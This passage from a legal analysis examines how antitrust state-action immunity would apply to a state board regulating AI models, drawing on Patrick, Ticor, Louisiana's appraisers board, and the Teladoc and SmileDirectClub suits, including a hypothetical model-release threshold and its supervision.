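If courts follow this approach, the scope of the AI board's statute largely determines who counts as an active market participant. A statute limited to frontier models covers a few companies, while one that covers all AI products also covers the founder of a small startup and the engineer whose employer sells diagnostic software to hospitals, both of whom a governor might have considered independent experts. This is in tension with *Town of Hallie*, where a city's broad powers made it less likely to serve any one trade. An AI board with broad powers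 may be harder for the frontier labs to dominate, but more of its members will do business in something it regulates.

If the board instead licenses independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that assess the risks of AI systems, auditors on the board would be regulating their own market, as the dentists were. A board run by AI auditors could set minimum fees for audits or require labs to buy audits more often. Louisiana's real estate appraisers board required appraisal management companies to pay appraisers at least the median fees in surveys the board had commissioned, according to a 2017 complaint by the Federal Trade Commission. The board investigated and punished companies that paid less. It later settled and agreed to rescind the rule.

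Lab employees look like customers in a market for audits, and Allensworth excludes customers from active market participants because they want good service at a low price. But a lab that buys an audit because the law requires it may prefer a lenient auditor, or an expensive process that smaller rivals can't afford. If the audit also determines who may sell a model, lab employees have much the same stake in the board's decisions as they would on a board that regulated models directly. They should probably count as active market participants, but the state could reasonably argue that they don't.

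The likeliest answers for each kind of member are these:

| Member | Board regulates frontier models | Board regulates all AI products | Board regulates AI auditing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current lab employee | Yes | Yes | Arguable, probably yes |
| Employee on leave with a right to return | Probably | Probably | Arguable |
| Former employee with unsold equity | Arguable | Arguable | Arguable, but weaker |
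| Investor | Yes if helping to run a lab, otherwise arguable | Same, and investors in smaller AI firms join the list | Yes if helping to run an auditing firm, otherwise arguable |
| Academic with lab funding | Probably not | Probably not, unless also running a startup | Probably not, unless also selling evaluations |
| Officer of a lab-funded nonprofit | Probably not, unless it is a trade group | Same | Yes if the nonprofit sells audits |
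| Paid auditor | Arguable | Arguable, but yes if also selling AI tools | Yes |
| Ally with no financial tie | No | No | No |

### When participants control a board

In the 2015 ruling, a majority of the seats was enough for active market participants to control the board, but nobody knows how small a share would be enough. Harris and Lee reported that some observers thought a board would be safe if members of the public held most of its seats, and that more cautious observers took "controlling number" to mean a majority of a quorum, the minimum number of members who must be present for a board to act.

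Suppose an AI board has nine seats, four for lab employees and five for members of the public, and can act when five members are present. If only five attend, three lab employees are a majority and can adopt a rule. Vacancies have a similar effect, as Harris and Lee warned. If two of the public seats are empty, the lab employees hold four of the remaining seven and are a majority even at full attendance.

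Allensworth proposes that participants control a decision if, by voting as a bloc, they can settle it without anyone else's agreement. Her example is a board of four nurses, two physicians and two consumers. The nurses are not a majority of the eight, but if five members are a quorum, nurses can easily be most of those voting. This seems the most sensible reading of "controlling number," because it explains why Kennedy did not write "majority." Under this test, legislatures also have an obvious remedy. They can bar the board from acting unless most of the members voting are non-participants.

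Her test is less clear about a minority that can block a decision but can't adopt one. If the nine-member board needed six votes to act, the four lab employees could block any decision. Usually this should not matter to antitrust law, because a rule that fails to pass restrains nobody. But if the law forbids a company to release a model until the board approves it, those four could keep a competitor's product off the market. A court that cared about the purpose of the 2015 rule would treat them as controlling that decision. The St. Louis commission, where half the members represented the taxi industry, could have raised a similar question if it required a majority to license a new competitor.

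A minority can also get its way because everyone else is divided. Allensworth mentions Britain's Conservatives, who had 302 of 650 seats in Parliament. They could form a majority with either of two other parties, while their opponents needed to combine at least four parties to exclude them. Corporate law also recognizes this kind of power. A Delaware court treated a company with five of eleven board seats as a controlling shareholder, partly because it had a long history of prevailing and its representative had "scared" the other directors.

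Industry members would probably gain influence on an AI board mainly through other members' habitual deference. If only the lab employees understand how a model was trained, the other members may follow their advice at every vote. Allensworth accepts that even a few experts can determine what a board does in this way, but she would not call it control. She relies on voting-rights cases in which the U.S. Supreme Court compared the sizes of electoral districts and refused to ask how much influence each representative had. She also points out that Kennedy wrote of a controlling "number," when he could have written "faction" or "interest."

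The argument from the word "number" is weak because the number that gives control could vary with the facts. The difficulty of proving control is a better reason to agree with her. If the minutes showed that the public members sided with the lab employees in every vote for five years, the public members may have been deferring, or the lab employees may have been right each time. A judge would have to understand the technical questions to tell which.

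### Rival labs on one board

Employees of competing frontier labs could be counted together toward control of a board. The North Carolina dentists were also competitors, and the Court counted all of them without asking whether their interests agreed.

Allensworth considers the harder case of boards that combine several occupations. In Georgia, one board regulates counselors, social workers and family therapists. Some clients would accept any of the three, so a rule that keeps out new family therapists also helps the other two groups. Colorado has a board for architects, engineers and land surveyors, who all work on the same building. Allensworth thinks the surveyors on the board may not object if the architects raise their fees, even though the client would have less to spend on surveying. Because the same people repeatedly vote together, each group can support the others' restrictions and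 expect the favor in return, much as the few sellers in a concentrated market can learn to keep prices high. Disagreement between the groups wouldn't excuse them either, since members of a cartel often quarrel over how to divide the profits and are still liable under antitrust law.

This argument comes from economic theory, not from evidence of how mixed boards vote. It depends on members meeting often and expecting to meet again, so it would apply less well to an AI board that makes one or two major decisions a year and replaces its members frequently.

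The labs would oppose each other on some questions. If one lab's models already pass a safety test and another's fail it, the first lab has reason to make the test mandatory and the second has reason to resist, so the second lab's employees are a useful check on the first.

The labs on a board have a common interest against competitors who have no seat. An established lab may easily afford a large fixed cost for each model, such as a compulsory audit, that may ruin a startup. The labs that sell access to their models also have a common interest against open-weight developers, who publish a model's parameters so that anyone can run it, which gives customers a cheaper substitute. Most frontier labs could easily obey a rule requiring every developer to be able to withdraw a model after release, but an open-weight developer could not, because it cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.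 If one of the labs on the board publishes its own models' weights, the labs may no longer vote together.

Safety is also a serious argument for such a rule, because nobody can recall a dangerous model once its weights are public. A lab employee who voted for it might have the mixed motives that Kennedy described, which is a good reason to count employees of rival labs together. Otherwise, a court would have to work out which labs stood to gain from each vote.

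### Narrow and broad readings

The case for reading both terms narrowly rests on predictability and expertise. A bright line lets a legislature design a board that it knows will be immune, which it could not do if courts looked at every grant, friendship and pattern of deference. Harris and Lee shared Alito's concern about losing practitioners' knowledge. They quoted Justice Breyer, who said at oral argument that he would want brain surgeons, not bureaucrats, to decide who may practice brain surgery. The problem could be worse in AI if many of the people who understand frontier models have worked for a lab, own shares in one or take its research money. Harris and Lee mentioned that some observers had suggested seating experts from an adjacent field as a partial solution. For an AI board, these might be specialists in computer security or aviation safety.

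The broad reading includes influence that doesn't require a seat. A lab can fund a member's research, help choose the nominees, or supply the only technical analysis the board sees. The Center for Public Interest Law (2015), a California advocacy group, urged the state either to supervise its boards or to give a supermajority of seats to "non-conflicted" members of the public. A person can have a conflict of interest without holding a license, so this standard excludes more people than Allensworth's does. A supermajority also means that public members can keep a majority despite absences, vacancies, or a member whom the state has wrongly classified as independent.

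Courts will probably choose something close to the narrow reading, at least on control, because they can apply it by counting members. The argument for treating members with large shareholdings as active market participants is stronger than the argument for including grantees or allies, because a shareholder gains directly when competition weakens.

A state designing an AI board should still plan for the broad reading. Supervising a board that did not need it only wastes some officials' time. It is much worse to assume wrongly that a board is independent, because the state may discover the mistake only when a startup sues and the board has no immunity. Losing immunity does not mean that the board broke the law, as Harris and Lee stressed, but the board would have to defend its safety rule under the Sherman Act.

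## What active supervision of a board requires

If lab employees control a state AI board, the state can protect the board from antitrust law by supervising it. In the dental board ruling, Justice Kennedy called the test flexible but named four requirements that apply in every case. The supervisor must have no stake in the market, must review the substance of a decision and not just the procedure behind it, and must be able to veto or change it. The state must also actually make a decision, because having the power to make one is not enough.

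Georgia's dental board later argued that the review could be "modest." The U.S. Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission replied that a supervisor must ask whether the decision carries out a policy the legislature clearly articulated or serves private interests. They also said that what a supervisor actually did is a question of fact, so a court cannot find supervision from the statute alone. A board that wants immunity therefore needs evidence of the review, and two older Supreme Court cases are the best guide to what that evidence must contain.

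### The surgeon in Astoria

Astoria, Oregon, had about 10,000 people and one hospital. Most of the hospital's doctors belonged to a private practice, the Astoria Clinic. A surgeon named Timothy Patrick turned down a partnership in the clinic and opened a competing practice. The clinic's doctors then sent him almost no patients, even when they had no general surgeon of their own. They often refused him consultations and criticized him for not getting them.

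In 1981 the hospital's doctors began a peer review, in which doctors judge a colleague's work, to end Patrick's right to practice there. A clinic partner chaired the hearing, and the panel's members refused to testify about whether they were biased against him. Patrick sued, and resigned from the hospital before the panel decided. A jury awarded him $650,000, which the trial court tripled. The federal appeals court found substantial evidence that the clinic's doctors had acted in bad faith, but threw out the verdict because it thought Oregon actively supervised peer review.

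In *Patrick v. Burget* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that active supervision requires state officials to "have and exercise power" to review particular anticompetitive acts and disapprove those that do not fit state policy. The defendants, doctors at a clinic, named three possible supervisors, and the Court rejected all of them.

Oregon's Health Division could require a hospital to set up a peer review procedure and could revoke its license if it refused. But the division could not overturn the reviewers' decisions, and Patrick was challenging a decision. Hospitals had to notify the state's Board of Medical Examiners when they ended a doctor's privileges, but the board could not reverse them either. It was unclear whether Oregon judges reviewed these decisions at all, and the state's highest court had said that judges should at most check for a reasonable procedure and some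 supporting evidence. The U.S. Supreme Court left open whether a fuller review by a court could ever count as supervision.

The Board of Medical Examiners had a further problem, which the Court did not rely on. When the clinic's doctors complained about Patrick two years earlier, a clinic partner chaired the board's investigating committee and drafted its letter of reprimand. The board withdrew the letter after Patrick went to court. Even if the board had been able to reverse the hospital's decision, one of Patrick's competitors might have led the review.

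A legislature could easily give an AI board the same three kinds of oversight: a department that checks whether the board followed its procedures, an annual report to the attorney general, and a right to sue. Under *Patrick*, these would not be enough unless someone could also overrule the board on the merits.

### Title insurance and the 30-day deadline

Oregon's officials had no power to overrule the doctors. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *FTC v. Ticor Title Ins. Co.* (1992), state officials had the power to reject privately set prices but hardly used it.

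Title insurance protects a property owner against hidden defects in ownership, such as a forged deed. The insurer searches public records before it issues a policy. In Connecticut, Wisconsin, Arizona and Montana, competing insurers set a common fee for these searches through a "rating bureau," a private body that they organized and the state licensed. The bureau filed the fees with the state insurance office, and they took effect unless the office rejected them within a fixed period, such as 30 days.

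An administrative judge at the FTC examined how the insurance offices had handled the filings. In 1983, Montana let new rates take effect immediately on the understanding that the bureau would send more profit data, and the judge found no evidence that it ever did. Wisconsin approved an increase in 1971 but did not receive the justification it had asked for until 1978. In 1981, its staff checked the figures behind an 11 percent increase but did not look into the insurers' expenses, although an official testified that real scrutiny was impossible without that step. A Connecticut official said he had carefully reviewed a 20 percent increase but had no authority to question some expense figures he considered quite high.

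The appeals court had granted immunity in all four states because each had a program with staff, funding and legal powers. Kennedy, writing for six justices, reversed that decision for Wisconsin and Montana and told the appeals court to reconsider the other two states.

The insurers argued that under Wisconsin and Montana law, the state's failure to reject the rates amounted to approval of their substance. Kennedy instead looked at the record. An official who lets a deadline pass may have studied the filing and agreed with it, or may never have opened it. If nobody opened it, the insurers alone chose the price, and voters could hardly hold any official responsible for it. Kennedy wrote that the potential for supervision is not "an adequate substitute for a decision by the State."

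Thirty-six states, including Wisconsin and Montana, told the Court that they did not want the broader immunity, and only four filed on the insurers' side. Kennedy agreed with the 36 that a state should be able to regulate an industry without accidentally exempting it from antitrust law.

The deadline did not cause the insurers to lose their immunity. In a 1985 case about motor carrier rates, proposed rates could also take effect without state action, but the state regularly held hearings and used the industry's proposals as a starting point. That case is weak authority, because the federal government had conceded that the state's supervision was active. Kennedy added that he was not questioning systems in which regulators check a sample of filings, or in which supervision lapses only occasionally. The test also does not measure how well a state regulates, so a supervisor can approve a foolish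 rule as long as the state really chose it.

An AI board might argue that it needs less supervision than the title insurers in *Ticor* did, because its rules would not fix prices. Kennedy's opinion in *Ticor* gives this some support, since he wrote that the decision should be read with the seriousness of price fixing in mind and that he was not prescribing a form of regulation for other purposes. But the North Carolina dentists had not fixed prices either, and in their case Kennedy applied the same requirements to boards generally, so a state would be unwise to rely on the distinction.

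### Louisiana's appraisers

The most detailed application of these requirements to a state board comes from Louisiana. After the housing crash, Congress wanted to stop lenders from choosing appraisers who would inflate home values, so the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required lenders to pay appraisers a "customary and reasonable" fee. Louisiana's legislature copied this standard and left enforcement to the state's Real Estate Appraisers Board, which adopted the median-fee rule that the FTC challenged in 2017.

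Louisiana's governor appointed all ten members of the state's real estate appraisers board and the state senate confirmed them, according to Judge Jones's opinion (2020) for the federal appeals court in *Louisiana Real Estate Appraisers Board versus United States Federal Trade Commission*. The governor could also remove a member for cause. In these respects the board was more accountable than North Carolina's, whose dentists elected one another. But eight of the ten members had to be certified appraisers, and the FTC's complaint (2017) alleged that no independent state officials had supervised the board's discretionary actions.

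The board replied that the legislature had supervised the fee rule. Its lawyers, Goldstein, Citron and colleagues, later told the Supreme Court in their *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* that committees of both houses had reviewed it. But according to a summary of the case by the National Association of Realtors, a trade group, the legislature held no hearings and the rule took effect automatically 45 days after the board submitted it. This process is very close to the one in *Ticor*, but with a longer deadline.

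After the FTC filed its complaint, Louisiana's governor issued an executive order to strengthen supervision. The order required the board to send its rules to the state's commissioner of administration and had a separate Division of Administrative Law review its enforcement. The board repealed the fee rule and issued a revised one. The commissioner approved it without holding a hearing or compiling a record, stating in a single sentence that the rule furthered the state's goals. The legislature received the revised rule and took no action, so it took effect in November 2017.

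The new review of enforcement was more substantial. The Division had 30 days to review each complaint or settlement. But when the board investigated a company and imposed a remedy, the Division could consider only whether the board had been "arbitrary or capricious." Under this standard, a decision usually stands if it has some rational basis, even when the reviewer would have decided differently. This is close to the limited review by Oregon's courts that the justices had found inadequate in *Patrick*.

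In April 2018 the FTC ruled that neither the original supervision nor the governor's changes were enough. The John Locke Foundation, a North Carolina think tank, quotes the three elements that the FTC used:

- an adequate factual record, which includes notice to the people affected and an opportunity for them to be heard;
- a written decision on the merits;
- a specific assessment, both quantitative and qualitative, of how the private action fits the standard that the legislature set.

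The FTC called these three factors guidelines and said that none is necessarily a prerequisite. It would normally find active supervision if all three are present, and inadequate supervision becomes increasingly likely as more of them are missing. Louisiana's revised rule had at most one, a written decision, and the FTC did not think the commissioner's one sentence qualified. The agency also rejected the argument that the mere possibility of companies challenging the board's enforcement in court counts as supervision.

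The board also argued that it didn't need supervision because most of its members did no residential appraisals. The FTC counted everyone who held a license from the board as an active market participant, whatever kind of property they appraised.

No court decided whether the FTC was right. The two commissioners who decided the question for the FTC had also issued the complaint. The board asked a federal trial judge to intervene, and in 2019 the judge paused the FTC's case after finding that the board's immunity defense was likely to succeed, according to Goldstein and colleagues. The Fifth Circuit, the appeals court that covers Louisiana, vacated that order in October 2020, but only because the trial judge lacked jurisdiction. Jones explained that a board controlled by its market participants is treated like a private party when it claims immunity, and must wait for a final decision before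 it appeals.

The Louisiana Real Estate Appraisers Board settled with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 2021, shortly before the administrative trial was due to begin. The FTC announced that the board could no longer adopt a fee schedule or do anything else that would raise or stabilize appraisers' fees. The board did not admit that it had broken the law, according to the FTC's analysis of the settlement (2021). The FTC announced the final agreement in April 2022, according to its case page for *In the Matter of Louisiana Real Estate Appraisers Board*.

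The board's lawyers complained that an agency can hardly know in advance how much supervision will be enough. They quoted Justice Scalia, who joined the majority in *Ticor* but agreed with the dissenters that its standard would be "a fertile source of uncertainty." They have a point. Nobody knows how long a hearing has to last or how thorough a decision has to be, and a federal judge apparently thought Louisiana would probably win on facts the FTC considered clearly inadequate. A court hearing a private lawsuit also doesn't have to adopt the FTC's three elements. But Louisiana is a poor example of the difficulty, because its officials could have held a hearing and explained their reasons without knowing exactly how much supervision was required.

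Louisiana's senate later unanimously resolved that the board's rules were "sovereign acts of the State of Louisiana and its legislature." The resolution probably would not have helped the board claim immunity, because a resolution by one chamber is not a statute, and the Court said in *Parker* that a state cannot create immunity just by declaring private conduct legal.

### Reviewing a threshold for releasing AI models

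Suppose a legislature creates a nine-member AI board and gives five seats to employees of frontier labs. The statute lets the board block the release of models that create an unreasonable risk of mass casualties. The board then adopts a biological weapons rule that requires companies to run a trial before they release a model. In the trial, 50 beginners attempt a set of laboratory tasks with the model's help, and 50 others attempt the same tasks with only a search engine. If the model raises the success rate by more than ten percentage points, the company may not release it. A trial costs $2 million, and the labs whose employees sit on the board already run similar ones.

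The supervisor could be an official in the attorney general's office or a state department, as long as the official has no stake in the market. A second committee of lab employees would not qualify. When North Carolina was considering an appraisal bill similar to Louisiana's law, the FTC urged legislators to consider supervision by independent officials from outside the appraisal industry. For an AI board, the state should also rule out any official who owns shares in a lab or has a job waiting at one.

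To build the record, the supervisor would publish the proposed rule, invite evidence and hold a hearing. Startups and open-weight developers should have a real chance to object, because they have no seats on the board and may not be able to afford the trials. The supervisor would need to read their objections along with the board's reasons, the cost estimates, and any alternatives the board rejected, such as a cheaper test or a different threshold.

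The supervisor would also need the trial results for each company's models, including those of the labs on the board. Suppose those labs' models raise the success rate by seven to nine points, and an outside competitor's model raises it by eleven. A threshold of ten points may be scientifically sound or a way to keep the competitor out. The supervisor can't judge which without asking why the board chose ten instead of six or twelve.

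The quantitative assessment would start by checking whether the test is accurate enough to support the threshold. With 50 people in each group, a ten-point difference can easily arise by chance, so the rule might block a harmless model or let a dangerous one through. The supervisor could require larger groups, which would make the trials more accurate but more expensive for startups. The assessment should then estimate how much the rule reduces the risk and how many companies it would keep out of the market.

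The qualitative part is about what the legislature meant. The supervisor would have to decide whether success at these laboratory tasks is a reasonable sign of a mass-casualty risk, and whether it can call a risk "unreasonable" without considering the model's benefits. The supervisor could answer these questions because the statute contains a standard. If the statute had only told the board to promote safe AI, the supervisor would have very little to compare the rule with.

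After that, the supervisor has to approve, reject or change the rule and explain the choice in writing. The explanation should deal with the main objections and give the supervisor's own reasons for accepting ten points. Repeating the board's reasons is risky. The Justice Department and the FTC criticized a certification by Georgia's governor partly because it described the purpose of a dental rule "as stated by the Board."

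The state's approval of the rule would not cover every later decision under it. If the board blocks a startup's model because it finds that the startup ran its trial badly, that decision is a separate restraint on competition. Under *Patrick*, a state official must be able to review that particular decision and reverse it on the merits. The "arbitrary or capricious" review that Louisiana used for enforcement would leave the board exposed to antitrust liability.

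The legislature can prevent a board's rule from taking effect through the supervisor's silence by reversing the usual default, so that the rule lapses unless the supervisor approves it within, say, 60 days. If the supervisor does nothing, the board has not restrained anybody and doesn't need immunity. The same default works much less well when the board blocks a particular model, because a dangerous model could go on sale while an overworked official was still reading the file. The statute could partly solve this by imposing a waiting period on every frontier model, whatever the board thinks of it. The waiting period would be immune because the legislature itself imposed it, and the supervisor could use the time to review the board's decision. If the supervisor missed the deadline, though, the state would have to either let a possibly dangerous model go on sale or risk antitrust liability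 by keeping it blocked.

### When only the labs have the evidence

The supervisor may not be able to get independent evidence for the ten-point threshold. If the labs ran all the trials, the board might send the supervisor only a summary of the results. An official who approved the rule from that summary would be much like Wisconsin's insurance staff, who checked the figures without examining the expenses behind them. The Justice Department and the FTC, relying on a 1996 federal appeals court ruling, argue that a supervisor with too little information may fail to review the substance of a decision.

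The statute should let the supervisor demand the underlying data from the labs as well as the board. The supervisor has to withhold approval until the data arrive. Officials in Montana and Wisconsin asked for more information but let the rates take effect without it.

The labs would have legitimate reasons to resist publishing everything. Some of the data would be trade secrets, and a detailed account of which tasks a model made easier could help someone build a weapon. The supervisor could read the data in confidence, but then startups could not respond to the most important evidence at the hearing. A state could let the startups' outside experts see the data under a confidentiality order, as courts often do with trade secrets. How much secrecy a court would accept is uncertain, because *Patrick*, *Ticor* and the Louisiana case did not involve information dangerous to disclose.

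The state could also pay a university to repeat some of the trials. A sample would probably be enough, given what Kennedy said about sampling. Finding qualified people with no ties to a lab might be harder than finding the money. An adviser with such ties does not automatically invalidate the review, because the official still makes the decision. But if the official can't understand the advice and simply adopts it, a challenger could fairly argue that the adviser did the supervising.

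The supervisor doesn't need to know as much as the labs do. An official can start from the labs' data, question the people who produced them, listen to a competent critic and reach a conclusion that a specialist would dispute. That should still count as the state's own judgment, because the test is not about how well the state regulates. An official who writes that the subject is too technical and defers to the board has not exercised judgment.

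If the supervisor can't get or evaluate the evidence, the safest course under antitrust law is to reject the rule, even if the labs on the board are right about the danger. The legislature could then enact the ten-point threshold itself. The threshold would be immune even if no legislator had seen the trial data, but the legislature would have to pass another law whenever the test needed to change.

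## Teladoc, SmileDirectClub and challenges by new technology firms

State supervision of a board matters most to companies that have no seat on it. Teladoc, which sells medical consultations by telephone, sued members of the Texas Medical Board two months after the 2015 ruling. SmileDirectClub, which straightened teeth by mail, later sued members of Georgia's dental board. In both cases, a board of practitioners had adopted a rule that threatened a cheaper way of providing care, and the board members failed to get the antitrust claim dismissed.

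### The Texas rule on physical examinations

Teladoc sold subscriptions mainly to employers. An employee who felt ill could request a consultation at any hour. A doctor licensed in Texas would read the patient's medical history, call the patient, and sometimes prescribe a drug, though never a narcotic. A consultation typically cost $40, compared with an average of $145 for a visit to a doctor and $1,957 for a visit to an emergency room, according to evidence before the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas in *Teladoc, Inc. v. Texas Medical Board* (2015).

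In June 2011 the board wrote to Teladoc that its rules already required a face-to-face examination before a doctor could prescribe. Teladoc alleged that Texas doctors had complained to the board about the competition. Under the board's rule, doctors had to reach a diagnosis through acceptable practices "such as" a patient history and a physical examination. In December 2014 a Texas appeals court held that by treating these examples as requirements, the board had changed the rule without following the procedure for doing so.

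The board responded in January 2015 with an emergency rule, which another state court suspended. On April 10 the board adopted a permanent rule that barred doctors from prescribing any "dangerous drug," which in Texas law means most prescription medicines, without a physical examination. The doctor and patient had to be in the same place, or the patient had to be at an established medical site. Teladoc alleged that 12 of the 14 board members who voted for the rule were practicing physicians, according to the *Brief for the United States and the Federal Trade Commission*, which the U.S. Department of Justice and the FTC filed on Teladoc's side in 2016.

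Teladoc and two of its doctors sued on April 29. Judge Robert Pitman blocked the rule a month later, five days before it was due to take effect. He stressed that the case was unusual because the board had chosen not to claim immunity at that stage. The board also did not dispute that a conspiracy existed, so the remaining question was whether the rule harmed competition without a good enough justification.

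The board's only justification was better medical care. It offered doctors' accounts of mistaken telephone diagnoses, including one about a patient who received ear drops for a sinus infection. Pitman called this evidence anecdotal. The board also said a California study of Teladoc had found that telephone consultations could lead to misdiagnosis and more follow-up care. Ateev Mehrotra, one of the study's two authors, told the court that these were hypotheses from the introduction. In his data, 6 percent of Teladoc calls led to follow-up care, compared with 13 percent of office visits and 20 percent of emergency room visits. That comparison isn't conclusive, because people who choose to telephone may be less ill, but the board had no better figures.

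Teladoc also had to show that it would suffer harm that money could not later repair. It earned 23 percent of its revenue in Texas, and its bankers had advised that its planned public offering would not go ahead if the rule took effect. Any damages would run to tens of millions of dollars, probably more than the board members could pay.

### Why court review and legislative oversight did not count

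The board asked Pitman to dismiss the case in July 2015, claiming immunity. By then the two sides had agreed to drop the claims against the board itself and against its members as individuals. Teladoc was still suing the members in their official capacities, and it wanted an order against the rules, not damages.

In December 2015, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas refused to dismiss the antitrust claim in its second *Teladoc, Inc. v. Texas Medical Board* opinion. Judge Pitman held that the board had to prove its immunity. Both sides accepted that the board needed active state supervision to be immune, so they argued only about whether Texas had provided any.

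The board relied first on review by the state's courts. Anyone harmed by a rule could ask a judge in Travis County to declare it invalid, but the judge would consider only whether the board had exceeded its authority under the statute. Texas courts had repeatedly said that they do not judge whether an agency's policy is wise. The board replied that statutes express state policy, so a judge who compares a rule with the statute is comparing it with that policy.

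This was probably the board's best argument. But a statute giving a board power to regulate medicine permits many different rules, and a judge who confirms only that a rule is permitted has left the choice among them to the doctors. The board could not cite any case in which a Texas court had rejected a rule for conflicting with state policy.

Pitman also objected that Texas judges could only strike a rule down, not modify it. This objection is weaker, because Kennedy had asked for a power to "veto or modify," and striking down a rule is a kind of veto.

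Texas courts could also review the board's disciplinary decisions, but they deferred to the board on the evidence, much as the Oregon courts in *Patrick* would have deferred to hospitals.

The legislature did even less to oversee the board. Texas periodically conducts a "sunset review" to decide whether each agency should continue to exist. The last one for the medical board was in 2005, before it adopted either of the rules Teladoc was challenging, and the next was due in 2017. The reviewers could not veto a rule. Legislative committees received every proposed rule but could only send the agency a statement for or against it. Teladoc alleged that no committee had sent one.

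Pitman found no supervision, so he did not decide whether Texas had clearly articulated a policy of displacing competition. The board might have done well on that question. State law at the time let it require a face-to-face consultation when a doctor providing telemedicine had never seen the patient, according to the Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2017), an official summary of the law that later removed this power. A legislature could give an AI board equally explicit power, and the board could still lose its immunity for lack of supervision.

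Teladoc's Sherman Act claim was the first against members of a licensing board to survive a motion to dismiss since the North Carolina ruling, according to *Teladoc Secures Win Against Texas Medical Board in Antitrust Dispute*, an announcement by Teladoc's own lawyers at Cleary Gottlieb.

### The abandoned appeal and the 2017 law

The board appealed to the Fifth Circuit in January 2016. It argued that its members might be specialists, who do not compete with Teladoc's doctors. The U.S. Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission replied that the board regulates the whole practice of medicine, and that a doctor in any specialty may want to protect office-based practice from telemedicine.

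The two agencies also objected more generally to relying on courts as supervisors, because a court reviews a rule only if somebody sues. One company would have to pay for the lawsuit while many others shared the benefit, so perhaps nobody would bring it, and the rule would then take effect without any decision by the state. The American Antitrust Institute, an advocacy group, had suggested that court review might be enough if it was available by right before a rule took effect, but conceded that this would not work in a case brought by consumers or the federal government. The agencies thought it made no sense for a board's immunity to depend on who was suing it.

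No appeals court ruled on any of this. In July 2016 the board asked Pitman to certify the immunity question for an early appeal, as a second route to the Fifth Circuit. He refused because the board had waited too long, according to Mintz's *Texas Medical Board's Appeal Must Proceed Under Existing Jurisdiction Arguments* (2016). The law firm King & Spalding reported that the Fifth Circuit let the board drop its appeal on October 17. The board gave no reason, but Teladoc said the board had described the decision as "purely strategic," according to MLex's *Texas Medical Board drops appeal in Teladoc case* (2016). The immunity ruling in *Teladoc* is therefore the opinion of one trial judge, which other courts may find persuasive but do not have to follow.

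The Texas legislature ended the dispute with a telemedicine law, which the governor signed on May 27, 2017, according to Healthcare IT News' *Teladoc drops Texas lawsuit as state adopts new telemedicine regulation*. The law took away the board's power to require a face-to-face consultation and let doctors establish a relationship with a new patient remotely, according to the Senate Research Center. Doctors who practice by telephone or video must meet the same standard of care as in person, and no agency may set a higher one. New medical regulations took effect in November. Teladoc dropped its suit within days, as Perlman (2017) reported in *Teladoc Drops Antitrust Suit Against Texas Med Board*.

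When the legislature decided the question, it chose the opposite of what the doctors on the board had. This fits Kennedy's worry that a board's policy may not be the state's, but it doesn't prove that the board defied state policy in 2015. The older statute had allowed a face-to-face requirement, and legislators can change their minds, especially after two years of litigation and publicity.

### Georgia's governor and the digital scans

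In 2016, Georgia's legislature passed the Georgia Professional Regulation Reform Act, which required the governor to "actively supervise" more than forty licensing boards and to approve or veto their rules. The bill cited the North Carolina ruling as the reason. Unlike Texas, Georgia now had, on paper, an official outside the profession who could reject a rule on its merits.

SmileDirectClub sold clear plastic aligners at a steep discount. According to the Eleventh Circuit's opinion in *SmileDirectClub, LLC v. Battle* (2021), a customer visited a shop, where a technician digitally scanned their teeth. A dentist with a Georgia license examined the scan at another location and, if there were no problems, prescribed the aligners, which arrived by mail.

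In 2018 the Georgia Board of Dentistry amended its rule on dental assistants. In practice, a technician could scan a customer's teeth only if a licensed dentist was in the building. According to SmileDirectClub, the board's eleven members included nine dentists and a dental hygienist. Governor Nathan Deal approved the amendment by signing a "Certification of Active Supervision."

The U.S. Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission argued that this certification was inadequate. It repeated the board's account of the rule's purpose, and its only other reason for approving the rule was that the board had authority to make it because it was "related to" the services of dental assistants. That reason concerns the board's powers, not whether or why Georgia wanted to keep technicians from scanning teeth without a dentist in the building. SmileDirectClub also alleged that the board had never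 given the governor the relevant information, in which case he could not have reviewed the rule's substance.

These criticisms concern the document, and the governor may have studied the rule carefully before signing a badly drafted form. Judge William Ray, the trial judge, therefore declined to decide the immunity question in May 2019. He wanted evidence about what the board had told the governor and whether the governor had reviewed the rule or merely "rubberstamped" it. A state that records its reasons when it approves a rule may be able to end a lawsuit at this stage. Georgia had not recorded its reasons, so its board faced an inquiry into what happened in the governor's office.

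The board members also argued that supervision was unnecessary because the governor's signature made the board's rule an act of the state itself. They said that the governor is the state, as the Arizona Supreme Court was in *Hoover*. The U.S. Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission answered that Georgia's governor, unlike the Arizona court, had not created the board and did not direct its work. The legislature gave the board its powers and gave the governor only the job of checking how the board used them.

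A governor's signature alone does not seem to be enough to comply with the 2015 ruling. If it were, a state could comply by having one official sign the rules of forty boards without reading them.

### What the 2020 and 2021 rulings decided

The Georgia board members appealed immediately. In August 2020 a panel of the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Georgia, ruled against them two to one. According to Justia's *SmileDirectClub, LLC v. Battle* (2020), a summary of the panel's ruling, the members had shown only the "mere potential" for supervision by the governor. His power and duty to supervise were not enough by themselves. Judge Gerald Tjoflat dissented, arguing that the court could not hear the appeal because Ray had not yet decided the immunity question.

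In December 2020 the full court decided on its own initiative to rehear the case, and in July 2021 its thirteen judges unanimously dismissed the appeal. They held that board members cannot appeal immediately when a trial judge denies them state-action immunity, and they did not decide whether the governor had supervised the board.

Federal appeals courts normally hear a case only after the trial court has finished with it. A narrow exception covers orders that conclusively settle an important issue separate from the merits and that an appeals court could not effectively review later. For example, some officials have a right not to be tried at all, which they would lose if they had to wait until after the trial to appeal. Since 1986 the Eleventh Circuit had treated state-action immunity as a right of this kind.

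Judge Jordan, writing for the full Eleventh Circuit, agreed with the two federal agencies that this was a mistake caused by the word "immunity." If a trial judge wrongly finds that the Sherman Act covers a board's rule, an appeals court can reverse the judgment later, and the state keeps its power to regulate. The board members argued that federalism made their case special. Jordan answered that, by this reasoning, states and their officials could appeal immediately whenever a judge rejected their claim that a statute did not cover their conduct.

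The panel's reasoning about supervision in *Battle* is not binding. In the Eleventh Circuit, a decision to rehear a case before the full court ordinarily vacates the panel's opinion, and the full court later held that the panel should never have heard the appeal. Another judge could still adopt the reasoning, which has some persuasive force because it follows closely from *Ticor* and *Patrick* and the two federal agencies endorsed it. The dismissal left Ray's order in place, but he had decided only that the immunity question needed evidence.

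### How long a board has to wait
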